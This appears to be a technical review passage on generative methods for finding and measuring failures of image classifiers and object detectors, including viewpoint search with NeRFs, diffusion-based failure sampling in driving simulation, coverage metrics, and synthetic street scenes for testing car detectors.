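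A generated worst case can still help testers find real failures. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) optimised diffusion images until a vision-language model wrongly answered that it could see a certain object, while a separate object detector found none. They then used each image only as a query to find similar pictures in a huge web collection, and kept those that produced the same disagreement. Together with text searches, this yielded more than 950,000 pictures for 380 kinds of object. For one model, PaliGemma, the optimised images led to 221,700 pictures and the text queries to 99,300. Some of the pictures may contain the object, since the separate detector can miss it. A tester could similarly collect real logos that resemble Kotuliak and colleagues' logos and count how many the detector being tested reports as signs.

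## Learning failure distributions that keep their variety

A search that looks only for low scores does not favor variety, so BBGAN could produce only a small part of YOLOv3's failures and still meet its objective. To increase variety, researchers have tried adding a reward for spread to the objective and, separately, training a diffusion model on a growing collection of failures and near-failures. They tested the first method on image classifiers and the second on a simulated driving system without a camera. The studies in this section did not test object detectors, but their methods could work on them. The diffusion study also measured how much of the true failure distribution its generator had learned, which Hamdi and colleagues did not do for BBGAN.

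### Objects rebuilt from photographs

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for camera positions from which a classifier misidentifies an object. They wanted to test real objects, for which nobody has a 3D model, so they built a neural radiance field (NeRF) of each object from 100 pictures. A NeRF is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To compute a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera, queries the network at points along it and adds up the colours:

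pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ · αᵢ · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is the share of light that the material there blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that the points in front of point i let through. If the first point is red and blocks a quarter of the light, and the second is blue and blocks all of it, the pixel is 25% red and 75% blue. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the pictures. The NeRF can then draw the object from new positions.

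A viewpoint v consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. One rotation angle, the yaw, covers the full circle. The group limited the others to keep the object recognisable to people.

### A reward for spread

ViewFool looks for a distribution p over viewpoints:

maximise over p: E[L(v)] + λ · H(p), with H(p) = −E[log p(v)]

L is the classifier's loss on the rendered picture, which is high when the classifier is wrong. H is the entropy of p, which is high when p spreads over many viewpoints, and λ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the best p puts all its probability on the single worst viewpoint, because an average can't exceed the maximum. With it, the ideal solution is

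p(v) ∝ exp(L(v)/λ)

This is the formula from the previous section with a uniform base distribution, so the second term now keeps viewpoints close to a uniform sample rather than patches close to real flowers.

The toy detector from the first section shows what the entropy term does. Its confidence was 0.92 from the front, 0.88 from the side, 0.25 from the rear and 0.10 from overhead. Under uniform sampling, the true failure distribution was half rear and half overhead. With L = −log(confidence), the ideal solution is as follows.

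| λ | Front | Side | Rear | Overhead | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 14% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 25% | 62% | 86% |

Raising λ brings back the rear view, but also the views that the detector handles well, and no value of λ gives the correct 50–50 split. This is because the loss is higher for 0.10 than for 0.25, even though both are failures. If L were 1 for every failure and 0 for everything else, λ = 0.1 would give almost exactly half rear and half overhead. Dong and colleagues use the ordinary loss, so even a perfect run would over-represent the most severe failures.

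The distribution Dong and colleagues actually use is also much simpler than the ideal one. Each of the six parameters follows a bell curve, squeezed to stay within the parameter's limits, so the method learns only six centres and six widths. At each of 100 steps, it draws 50 viewpoints, renders them and records the losses. It then moves the centres towards the viewpoints with high losses, and widens each curve if those viewpoints lie far from its centre or narrows it if they lie close. The team could in principle have computed exact gradients through the NeRF, but this would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one 400 × 400 picture. Their method needs only the loss values, so it treats the classifier as a black box, as BBGAN does.

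### How broad is the result?

The group tested ViewFool on 100 detailed 3D models, learning a separate distribution for each. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, an image classifier. The last column shows the average of the parameters' standard deviations after rescaling each parameter to run from −1 to 1, as Hamdi and colleagues did for BBGAN.

| Method | Views that fool ResNet-50 | Spread of yaw | Average spread |
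|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 54.0% | 104° | 0.577 |
| ViewFool, λ = 0 | 92.0% | 4.6° | 0.050 |
| ViewFool, λ = 0.001 | 90.6% | 15.7° | 0.106 |
| ViewFool, λ = 0.01 | 88.8% | 21.6° | 0.115 |
| ViewFool, λ = 0.1 | 88.9% | 22.2° | 0.121 |
| ViewFool, λ = 1 | 77.0% | 23.9° | 0.138 |

At λ = 0.01, ViewFool's chosen setting, the entropy term more than doubles the spread of the distribution but lowers the success rate by three percentage points. The gain is worth the loss, but the distribution is broad only compared with the one ViewFool learns without the term. Its spread of 0.115 is about the same as BBGAN's 0.119, although the two methods vary different parameters.

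The spread should also have grown much more with λ. Near a smooth peak in the loss, giving the distribution a width of σ lowers the average loss by about cσ²/2, where c measures how sharp the peak is. The entropy term contributes λ · log σ, so the objective is greatest at σ = √(λ/c). Raising λ a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, should therefore make the distribution about ten times as wide, or as wide as the limits allow, but it became only a fifth wider. The runs may have stopped before they converged, which would also explain why the version with λ = 0 had not collapsed to a point.

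Entropy is also useful because a camera can't return to an exact position and a NeRF is never a perfect copy. A failure at one precise viewpoint may be due to a flaw in the rendering, while failures across a whole region are more likely to involve the object. Dong and colleagues checked this by rendering the original 3D models from the centre of each learned distribution. Without the entropy term, success against ResNet-50 fell from 96% on the NeRF's pictures to 87% on the originals. With it, success fell from 98% to 91%. For ViT-B/16, a transformer classifier, success on the originals was 77% without the term and 88% with it. With 100 objects, the difference for ResNet-50 could easily be due to chance, but the difference for ViT-B/16 is more persuasive.

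They also tried eight real objects, including a toy school bus, a pineapple and a shoe, filming each from viewpoints near the learned one. ResNet-50 was wrong in 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of them and never wrong for the eighth, an orange. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the footage is closer to eight independent samples than to 800. To judge what the search added, we'd also need the error rate on random views of the same objects, since ResNet-50 already misclassified more than half of the random views of the 3D models.

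### From one Gaussian to several

A single Gaussian can describe only one region of failures. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, plotted ResNet-50's loss against camera angles and found several separate regions of high loss. Their successor to ViewFool, GMVFool, therefore learns a mixture of K Gaussians, each with its own weight, centre and widths.

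| Method | Success, ResNet-50 | Entropy | Success, Swin-B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random views | 64.1% | – | 19.9% | – |
| ViewFool | 91.5% | −10.14 | 73.9% | −10.71 |
| GMVFool, K = 3 | 89.2% | −3.75 | 72.5% | −4.05 |
| GMVFool, K = 5 | 91.6% | −0.69 | 70.2% | −1.07 |

Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, so only the differences matter. Separate regions can explain only a small part of the increase. The entropy of a mixture exceeds the average entropy of its components by at most log K, which is 1.6 for K = 5, but the entropy for ResNet-50 rose by about 9.5. The remaining 7.9 would require each Gaussian to be about 3.7 times as wide in all six parameters. If so, a single Gaussian could probably also have been much wider without lowering its success rate, which again suggests that ViewFool's runs stopped early.

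The entropy term also does little to keep the components apart. With λ = 0.01, moving five identical Gaussians to five separate regions raises the objective by at most 0.01 × log 5 = 0.016. The classification loss is 2.3 when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.10, so a tiny difference in loss between regions outweighs this increase. The variety of a mixture therefore probably depends more on where its components start. Ruan and colleagues report that surplus components overlap or fade when an object has few regions of failure, so K is an upper limit on the number of regions the method can find.

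An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), reports that GMVFool takes three minutes per object, compared with eight hours for ViewFool. The speedup probably comes from Instant-NGP, a much faster kind of NeRF that ViewFool can also use, rather than from the mixture.

### Training on difficult viewpoints

The speed made it practical to train classifiers on the views that fool them. The group calls this viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT):

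minimise over the classifier's weights: Σ over objects of max over p of { E[L(v)] + λ · H(p) }

The inner part finds difficult views of each object, and the outer part trains the classifier to recognise the object from them. After a first pass over all objects, each round of training updates the distribution of one randomly chosen object per class.

The distributions lost variety late in training, even with the entropy term and 15 Gaussians per distribution. Ruan and colleagues had noticed that objects of the same class, such as different sofas, have similar regions of failure, so they sometimes drew an object's views from the distribution of another object in its class. This reduced the loss of variety.

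The experiment used 1,000 3D models from 100 classes, with a tenth of the models held out for testing. The table gives accuracy on views that GMVFool selected for their difficulty.

| Views added to training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Typical views | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Views from ViewFool | 58.8% | 82.0% |
| Views from GMVFool | 59.6% | 83.1% |

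Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. Random views alone produced much of the improvement, especially for ViT-B/16, but learned views added another 16 to 26 points. The mixture beat a single Gaussian by about one point here and by three to five points on views from ViewFool. There were only about 100 test objects, so this is weak evidence that the extra variety helped.

VIAT improved ResNet-50's accuracy by 50 points on renders but by only one or two on photographs. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions, and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, a set of video frames of everyday objects. Training on difficult renders seems to have helped ResNet-50 mostly with other renders, or the photographs contained few views as extreme as those in its training.

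Both groups also turned their views into benchmarks. Dong and colleagues' ImageNet-V has 10,000 renders, and none of the 40 classifiers they tested exceeded 50% accuracy on it, although most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views. ImageNet-V+, from GMVFool, has about 100,000 renders, and the best of 40 standard classifiers reached 29.4%. Vision-language models did better but still lost accuracy. The largest BLIP-2 model identified 83.8% of the same objects from ordinary views and 57.9% from the difficult ones. These models are several years old, and Leinberger's 2026 tests suggest that some newer networks recognize objects better from unusual views.

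VIAT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-V+ from 11.8% to 75.5%, but the comparison overstates the method's benefit. The group had selected the benchmark's views to fool ViT-B/16, which lowered the model's starting score, and had used 900 of the benchmark's 1,000 objects for training.

The extended version also looks for neighbourhoods of viewpoints in which the classifier's answer cannot change, the opposite of failure regions. The method averages the classifier's output over random viewpoints around a natural one, and it can guarantee a larger neighbourhood when the top class has a larger lead in this average. VIAT raised the average radius of these neighbourhoods for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to at most 18° of yaw if only yaw changes. The guarantee holds with high probability, and only for the averaged classifier on rendered views.

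### What a detector version would need

No one appears to have extended ViewFool or GMVFool to object detectors. *Adv3D* (2023) uses NeRFs to create adversarial examples for 3D detectors in driving scenes, but not to learn a distribution of difficult viewpoints. Later work on viewpoints, such as *Omniview-Tuning* (2024), moved to vision-language models.

Adapting ViewFool to detectors would be simple in principle, because it needs only one number for each image. A tester could replace the classification loss with −log Q, where Q is the detector's highest confidence for the true class, and compute the true box from the density in the NeRF. The background would need more care. ImageNet-V shows every object on plain white, but a detector has to separate objects from their surroundings and can also report objects that are not there.

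*ALLUDE* (2026) tested attacks on detectors in simulation and found that the camera's path was the second-strongest influence on attack success, an effect that tests from fixed viewpoints would have missed. The path accounted for 10% of the fit of the paper's statistical model.

### Measuring coverage

Spread and entropy describe only the generator, so they don't measure how much of the failure distribution is missing. Measuring that requires a sample of true failures for comparison.

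*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example with two modes, or separate regions of failure. A scene consists of two numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails if the second number is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. By symmetry, each region contains half of all failures. About 3.6 scenes per million fail.

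A generator that produces only failures from the right-hand region has an AFR of 100% but covers 50% of the failures, like the generator in the first section that produced only overhead views.

Formally, let y₁ … y_M be the generated scenes. The AFR, which the diffusion studies call the failure rate, is

AFR = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[Q(yⱼ) ≤ ε]

Coverage compares the generated scenes with N true failures x₁ … x_N, usually found by random sampling. Around each true failure, the tester draws a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other true failures. Where failures are common the balls are small, and where they are rare the balls are large. Then

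coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[at least one generated scene lies in the ball around xᵢ]

Naeem and colleagues proposed this measure and a companion, density, in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). Density is the average number of balls each generated scene falls into, divided by k. It is low when a generator produces scenes unlike the true failures. Density can't replace coverage, because the one-sided generator would have a density of about 1, the value for a perfect copy, as long as its scenes are typical of the right-hand region.

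Even a perfect generator has an expected coverage slightly below 1, because it leaves some balls empty by chance. If M and N are equal and large, this expected value is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.97 for k = 5 and 0.999 for k = 10. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) uses k = 10.

A larger problem is that coverage rises with the number of generated scenes. For example, suppose a generator produces the right-hand region 99% of the time and the left-hand region 1% of the time, and is compared with 1,000 true failures at k = 5. Its expected coverage is about 0.55 with 1,000 generated scenes and over 0.99 with 100,000, although the proportions are equally wrong in both cases. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only when the sample sizes match. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024)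 found density unreliable with large samples.

### A diffusion model trained on near-misses

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) measures both AFR and coverage for a simulated car at a four-way junction. The car enters from the south while a second car, the intruder, enters from one of the four roads. At each of 23 moments, the first car receives four numbers giving the intruder's relative position and velocity, with random errors added, and uses them to set how hard it accelerates or brakes. The simulation has no camera or detector, so the errors stand in for the mistakes a real perception system might make.

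A failure is a collision. The score ρ is the smallest distance between the two cars during the run, so it is zero if they collide. Given the cars' starting positions and speeds, the generator must produce sequences of 23 × 4 = 92 errors that lead to a collision. The base distribution is independent Gaussian noise, so small errors are more likely than large ones.

The group trained a separate diffusion model for each of the intruder's four roads, in the following loop.

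1. Draw random starting positions and random error sequences, run the simulations and record ρ for each.
2. Train the diffusion model on all of these sequences, together with their starting states and scores, and find the cut-off below which the lowest 10% of the scores fall.
3. Draw new starting states, each with a target for ρ between zero and the cut-off, and have the model generate a sequence for each.
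4. Simulate these sequences, add them to the stored data and set a new cut-off at their lowest 10%.
5. Train the model on all stored sequences at or below the new cut-off, and repeat from step 3 until the cut-off stops falling or reaches zero.

The loop resembles the cross-entropy method, with a diffusion model in place of the Gaussian. It can start without any collisions because near-misses lead the model towards collisions. Each round used a batch of 256, and the model for an intruder from the south converged after about five rounds. Random simulation in that scenario takes about 688,000 runs to produce one collision.

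Two features help preserve variety. All collisions have the same score, so the loop, unlike BBGAN's selection, cannot favour severe failures over mild ones. Old failures also remain available in the stored data if the model stops producing them. But neither the loop nor BBGAN's boosting uses weights to correct for an early model that happens to favour one kind of collision.

Delecki and colleagues had introduced most of this loop a year earlier, for systems that always start in the same state. Their simulated lunar lander fails only about once in two million runs, so collecting true failures by random sampling took two billion simulations and 520 days of computing time.

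### Comparison with 771 million random simulations

Wang and colleagues ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to obtain the true failures. They stopped after roughly 1,000 to 1,900 collisions per scenario, then compared the cars' paths in these collisions with the paths in collisions from the diffusion model. They also ran the cross-entropy method (CEM) with a single Gaussian.

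| Intruder from | Random simulations per collision | AFR, diffusion | AFR, CEM | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 688,000 | 21.34% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| North | 1,300 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 46,000 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 11,000 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

In the south scenario, the diffusion model caused a collision in about one in five runs, roughly 147,000 times the random rate, while CEM found none. Wang and colleagues point out that the failures in this scenario are widely scattered, which a single Gaussian can't represent. A mixture of Gaussians, which Delecki and colleagues used as their baseline, would have been a fairer comparison.

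The results were less striking in the other three scenarios, where the diffusion model's AFR was between 0.48% and 1.60%. In the north, CEM's AFR was almost three times as high as the diffusion model's, but it achieved this by concentrating on part of the failure distribution, and its coverage was about half as high. A developer would choose CEM to find one collision quickly in the north, but the diffusion model to learn what kinds of collision occur.

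These low rates don't necessarily mean that the diffusion model learned badly, because the generator does not control the intruder's behaviour or the first car's destination, which are also random. An error sequence that led to a collision in one run may be harmless in the next, so even a perfect sample from the failure distribution would have an AFR below 100%. Rerunning the error sequences from the random collisions, with the same starting states, would show what AFR to expect from a perfect sample.

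Coverage in the south was 0.80, so about 200 of the 1,028 true collisions had no generated collision nearby. With k = 5, a perfect generator would miss only about 30. A few rare paths can't account for 200 misses, but Wang and colleagues attribute them to a few paths with unusual sideways movement, caused by odd steering after the cars had already collided, which would make the misses unimportant for safety. In the west, the model missed more than half of the true collisions. The paper's conclusion that coverage was high in all scenarios is therefore too generous, although the diffusion model beat CEM on coverage wherever the two could be compared.

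The true failures also apply only to the chosen noise level, which the group set to produce a reasonable number of collisions rather than to match a real sensor. The published variance is 1/0.15, a standard deviation of about 2.6, while the cars start less than one unit from the junction. Unless the noise is on a different scale from the road, the simulated car's sensor readings were mostly noise.

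This method draws errors independently at every moment, which is a poor model of an object detector because a detector that misses a partly hidden car in one video frame will probably miss it in the next. A tester with recordings of a real detector's errors could use them as the base distribution and keep the rest of the method. The resulting failures might be quite different, because a car can often recover from one bad reading but not from two seconds with no readings.

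## Street scenes built from car layouts

SCROD and its successor BEV2EGO use generative models only to generate the test images. Ordinary random sampling determines the layout, including the cars, their positions and their surroundings. Testers then find failures by scoring the detector on each image. The base distribution is therefore known, as it is for a Scenic program, but nobody has to build 3D models of cars or streets.

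### Drawing one car

*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) describes a chain of several image models that lets a tester choose a car's type, colour, angle and size. SCROD (Segment, Control, Rotate, Outpaint and Detect) starts from a side-view photograph of a car.

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects, cuts the car out of the photograph.
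2. An edge detector traces the car's lines. ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a guide picture, draws a new car along those lines in the chosen colour.
3. SAM cuts out the new car, and Zero-1-to-3, a diffusion model that draws an object from a new angle, turns it. Another model sharpens the result.
4. The software shrinks the car and moves it to its place in the picture.
5. An outpainting model fills in everything around the car, following a text prompt that names the setting.

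These steps take about 50 seconds per picture on one data-centre graphics card. Testers can skip the fifth step and run the detector on the car against a plain colour.

Since the photograph shows only the side of the car, Zero-1-to-3 has to invent the front and the rear. This may explain why all five detectors had error rates between 83% and 98% on a black sports car turned by 90° against a plain blue background. Their most common wrong labels were aeroplane, mouse, kite and giraffe. Boreiko and colleagues argue that an error found mainly in one detector does not come from the generator, because the other detectors recognise the same car. That is a good defence of most of their examples, but by the same reasoning, an error that all five detectors share could well come from a badly generated image.

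### From a map to a street

BEV2EGO extends the method to several cars. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) start from a bird's-eye view (BEV) of a crossroads and convert it to a driver's first-person view (EGO). The software chooses one car's position and heading at random. It then places a second car 15 to 45 units away along each axis of the map, pointing in roughly the same or the opposite direction. It also picks from five car types, 11 colours and six backgrounds, and may reduce the picture's resolution by a factor of up to four to imitate a weaker camera.

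Suppose the first car is 20 units to the right of the camera and 100 units ahead, and the second is 60 to the right and 130 ahead. The camera matrix converts positions on the map to positions in the picture:

P = K (R | −RC)

C is the camera's position, R its rotation, and K contains the focal length f. For a camera that looks straight ahead, the horizontal part reduces to

position in the picture = f × distance to the side / distance ahead

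With f = 500 pixels, the centres of the two cars are 100 and 231 pixels to the right of the picture's centre. Apparent size shrinks with distance in the same way, so if both cars are 40 units long and stand side-on, they appear about 200 and 154 pixels long. The first car then covers pixels 0 to 200 and the second covers 154 to 308, so the nearer car hides about 30% of the other.

BEV2EGO also has to work out which side of each car faces the camera, because it has only flat pictures of the cars. A car straight ahead that stands side-on shows exactly its side. If it moves to the right without turning, part of its front or rear comes into view. The visible angle α̂ is the car's angle on the map, α, plus its direction from the camera:

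α̂ = α + arctan(distance to the side / distance ahead)

In the example, α is 0° for both cars, but their viewing angles from the camera are 11° and 25°. The formula also matches the paper's illustration, in which a car at 45° moves right until its viewing angle is 90°, directly from the front or rear. The paper's written definition can't be right, because it uses the angle between a circle's tangent and its radius, which is always 90°.

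SCROD's models draw each car at the angle from which it is seen, and BEV2EGO pastes the cars into an empty frame. A diffusion model takes this frame, a mask showing the road, and a text prompt, and fills in the rest of the image. It does this nine times, each time with a different seed, which sets the random starting noise. The layout supplies the true boxes, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

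### Cars that grow or leave the road

Painting models often continue an object past its outline, which Boreiko and colleagues call over-generation. In one SCROD example, the standard model turned a car into a larger object. Over-generation can make a correct detection count as a failure. If the model enlarges a car from 100 × 40 pixels in the layout to 140 × 60, a perfect box around the painted car has an IoU of only 4,000/8,400 = 0.48 with the layout's box.

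The group reduced this problem in SCROD by fine-tuning the model on 19,721 photographs, but the fine-tuned model had no information about where the road should be. In BEV2EGO's scenes, it made some cars appear to drive on trees or the sea. For BEV2EGO, the group therefore trained a ControlNet with road masks, using about 5,400 street photographs, and combined it with the standard model.

*Learning the Distribution of Object Detector Failures with Generative Models* compares four painting models on 120 two-car scenes, with nine pictures per scene. To measure how much painting enlarged a car, it uses SAM to outline the car again and computes the IoU between the new and original outlines. It checks the content by giving a visual question-answering model questions such as whether there is an asphalt road and whether the sedan is blue. Two further measures compare the pixels inside the car's outline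 before and after painting.

| Painting model | Receives a road mask | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inpainting | no | keeps the car's pixels, but enlarges cars and misplaces some |
| SCROD's fine-tuned model | no | changes the car's pixels most and misplaces some cars |
| ControlNet alone | yes | keeps the road, but changes the car's colour and adds artefacts |
| ControlNet and inpainting | yes | best on outline and content, and keeps the car's pixels about as well as inpainting |

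The combined model was the sensible choice, but the checks have gaps. The outline test covers only fully visible cars, so it doesn't show whether the model also enlarges partly hidden ones. The questions cover whether there is a road and whether the cars are driving, but not whether the cars are on the road. The averages also reveal little about the worst pictures, which a search for low scores is especially likely to select. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes flawed pictures as a common problem in this field.

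### The Mean Median Score

Boreiko and colleagues measure failure with the Mean Median Score (MMS), for which lower is better:

MMS = average over IoU thresholds γ of [1 − median over the nine pictures of c(γ)]

Here c(γ) is the detector's highest "car" confidence among boxes that overlap the true box by at least γ. If no box does, c(γ) is 0. For a partly hidden car, a box counts if it fits either the whole car or the visible part, because detectors differ in which of the two they draw a box around.

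The median reduces the influence of pictures that went wrong by chance. The following invented scenes have the same average confidence at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but very different scores.

| Scene | Confidence in the nine pictures | Mean | Median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.36, 0.35, 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

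In scene A, the detector does badly on three of the nine pictures, perhaps because the model generated something odd in them. In scene B, its confidence is low on five of the nine, so the layout is more likely to be difficult. A high score therefore indicates a systematic error. But a detector can miss the car in four of the nine pictures and still get a low score, even if those four streets are realistic.

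The full score averages over the same ten IoU thresholds as COCO's AP. If every box in scene A has an IoU of 0.78, the score is 0.10 at the six thresholds up to 0.75 and 1 at the other four, which gives an MMS of 0.46.

### Why the ranking differs from COCO's

The group scored ten models on 1,200 two-car scenes, or 10,800 pictures. Eight were detectors trained on COCO, including the transformer-based RT-DETR. The table shows MMS multiplied by 100, as the group reports it.

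| Detector | COCO AP | MMS at IoU 0.5 | MMS, all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 | 34.0 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 35.8 |
| RT-DETR-x | 54.0 | 17.9 | 35.5 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 46.3 |
| YOLOv8x | 52.8 | 32.6 | 46.3 |
| YOLOv5x | 49.8 | 33.1 | 47.5 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 64.5 |

YOLOv5x6 had the highest AP on COCO, but its MMS at an IoU of 0.5 was almost three times that of Faster R-CNN. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that developers should test detectors on their weakest subgroups as well as on average. The advice is good, but the figures in this table are averages over all 1,200 scenes, so the disagreement between AP and MMS must have another cause.

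The five YOLO models rank in the same order at an IoU of 0.5 as they do on COCO. Only the comparison between detector families is surprising, and differences in how the families set confidence scores could explain it. AP depends only on how a detector orders its boxes, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, but MMS uses the confidence itself. A detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.68 has an MMS of 32. One that finds 90% of the cars with a confidence of 0.99 and completely misses the rest has an MMS of 11, even though only this second detector misses any cars at a confidence cut-off of 0.5.

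There is some evidence that Faster R-CNN benefits from this. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) found a version of it consistently overconfident about pedestrians in COCO. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde et al., 2022) reports that detectors' probabilities are usually poor, and cautions that post-processing steps such as NMS might bias an evaluation of them. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das et al., 2026) compared detectors including Faster R-CNN and DETR on real driving images, and found that YOLO detectors had the smallest mismatch between confidence and correctness. These studies used other versions of the detectors or other data, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

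SCROD's results also fit this explanation. Boreiko and colleagues counted wrong outcomes instead of averaging confidences, and the ranking reversed, with average error rates of 7% for YOLOv5x6 and 27% for Faster R-CNN. But their pictures showed a single car on a plain background, so the difference in scenes could also explain the reversal. A tester could separate the two explanations by setting the confidence cut-offs so that every detector makes the same number of false detections on real photographs, then counting the cars each one misses in the 1,200 scenes. MMS also has no penalty for false detections, so a detector that reported "car" everywhere with full confidence would get a perfect score. Matching the cut-offs this way would fix that weakness too.

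Image size is a less likely cause. YOLOv5x6's training images were 1280 × 1280 pixels, much larger than BEV2EGO's examples, but YOLOv5x, whose training images were smaller, did no better.

The other two models, OneFormer and Mask2Former, are segmentation networks trained on street photographs, and the group drew boxes around their output. They scored 8.6 and 14.7 at an IoU of 0.5. Networks trained on real streets can therefore usually recognise the cars in these pictures, so badly drawn cars are unlikely to explain most of the YOLO models' high scores. All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones such as YOLO26.

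### Car types, colours and small changes

At an IoU of 0.5, sports cars were the hardest type for every detector in the table below except YOLOv8n.

| Car type | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR-l | YOLOv5x6 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv5n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 7.3 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 |
| Sedan | 11.3 | 18.4 | 28.5 | 44.8 | 51.6 |
| SUV | 10.6 | 15.4 | 31.5 | 36.2 | 43.2 |
| Smart car | 11.8 | 18.6 | 35.6 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
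| Sports car | 14.6 | 19.6 | 36.1 | 48.2 | 57.0 |

If the 2,400 cars divide evenly among the types, the standard errors are at most about 2.3 points. For most of the detectors, sampling error could then explain the gap between smart cars and sports cars, but not the gap between coupes and sports cars. However, the generated cars follow the outlines of source photographs. If only a few photographs represent each type, the results for sports cars may reflect those particular cars rather than sports cars in general.

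The pattern also depends on the layout. The group repeated the test with three larger cars, two in one lane and one coming the other way. The ten models ranked similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78. However, smart cars were now the easiest type for RT-DETR-l, and for YOLOv5x6, every type except the coupe scored between 32.7 and 33.9.

Colour had no consistent effect across car types. Faster R-CNN scored 26.0 on black sports cars and 7.6 on grey ones, but did better on black SUVs than on white ones. Each of the 55 combinations of type and colour has only about 44 cars, so some of the extremes are probably due to chance. Averaged over the ten models, highways were the hardest background for four of the five types. This is surprising, since real highways are full of cars, and it may be due more to how the painting model draws highways than to the detectors.

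The group also looked for single changes that reverse a result. In a lakeside scene, Faster R-CNN labelled a black sports car as a boat when a green SUV partly hid it. Either hiding less of the car or changing its colour corrected the label. When a red sports car hid slightly more of a blue coupe, YOLOv5n's confidence fell from 0.32 to 0. However, a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the coupe in both pictures.

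SCROD's examples are similar. FCOS, another detector, labelled a purple coupe as a suitcase in all 16 pictures of a scene, but as a car in all 16 after Boreiko and colleagues turned it by 10°. RetinaNet, a fifth detector in that study, labelled an orange smart car as a truck or bus, and a black one as a car. Each set of 16 pictures used the same drawing of the car and varied only the background. Turning or recolouring the car required a new drawing, so a flaw in the old one would affect all 16 pictures and then disappear. Another example is more convincing because resizing reuses the same drawing. FCOS labelled a purple SUV as a bus in all 16 pictures when it was shrunk by a factor of 4.5, but as a car in 13 when it was shrunk by a factor of 2.

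The group chose these scenes because a detector did badly on them, so many other changes might also have helped. Redrawing the same car several times in the same colour would show whether the colour mattered.

### Comparing with real cars

Boreiko and colleagues also tested how well their findings carry over to real cars. They photographed two cars, cut them out of the photographs with SAM, and slid one in front of the other by varying amounts. This gave 600 pictures on six backgrounds. They computed MMS at each level of occlusion and compared it with the scores for generated cars seen from the side. The rank correlation between the real and generated results averaged 0.91 for five detectors across the levels of occlusion.

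A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. With five detectors, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers it from 1 to 0.90, so the two orders were nearly the same. With all ten models, the correlation fell to 0.66. The group still describes this as good transfer, but two orders can differ considerably at that value.

This check covers only occlusion in side views, not snow, colour, low resolution or cars seen from the front, and its "real" pictures are composites with pasted cars. A matching order also doesn't mean that a detector fails on the same scenes or equally often. If Faster R-CNN gives high confidences everywhere, it will rank well on both sets of pictures, however unrealistic the generated ones are. The correlation therefore doesn't resolve the doubt about comparing confidences between families.

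A stricter test is to generate a copy of a real scene and run the same detector on both. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt recorded drives in a detailed virtual model of two Korean districts and used a diffusion model to make the renders look like photographs. They tested three detectors that estimate 3D boxes, all trained on real images.

| Detector | mAP, real frames | mAP, rendered copies | mAP, after the diffusion model |
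|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

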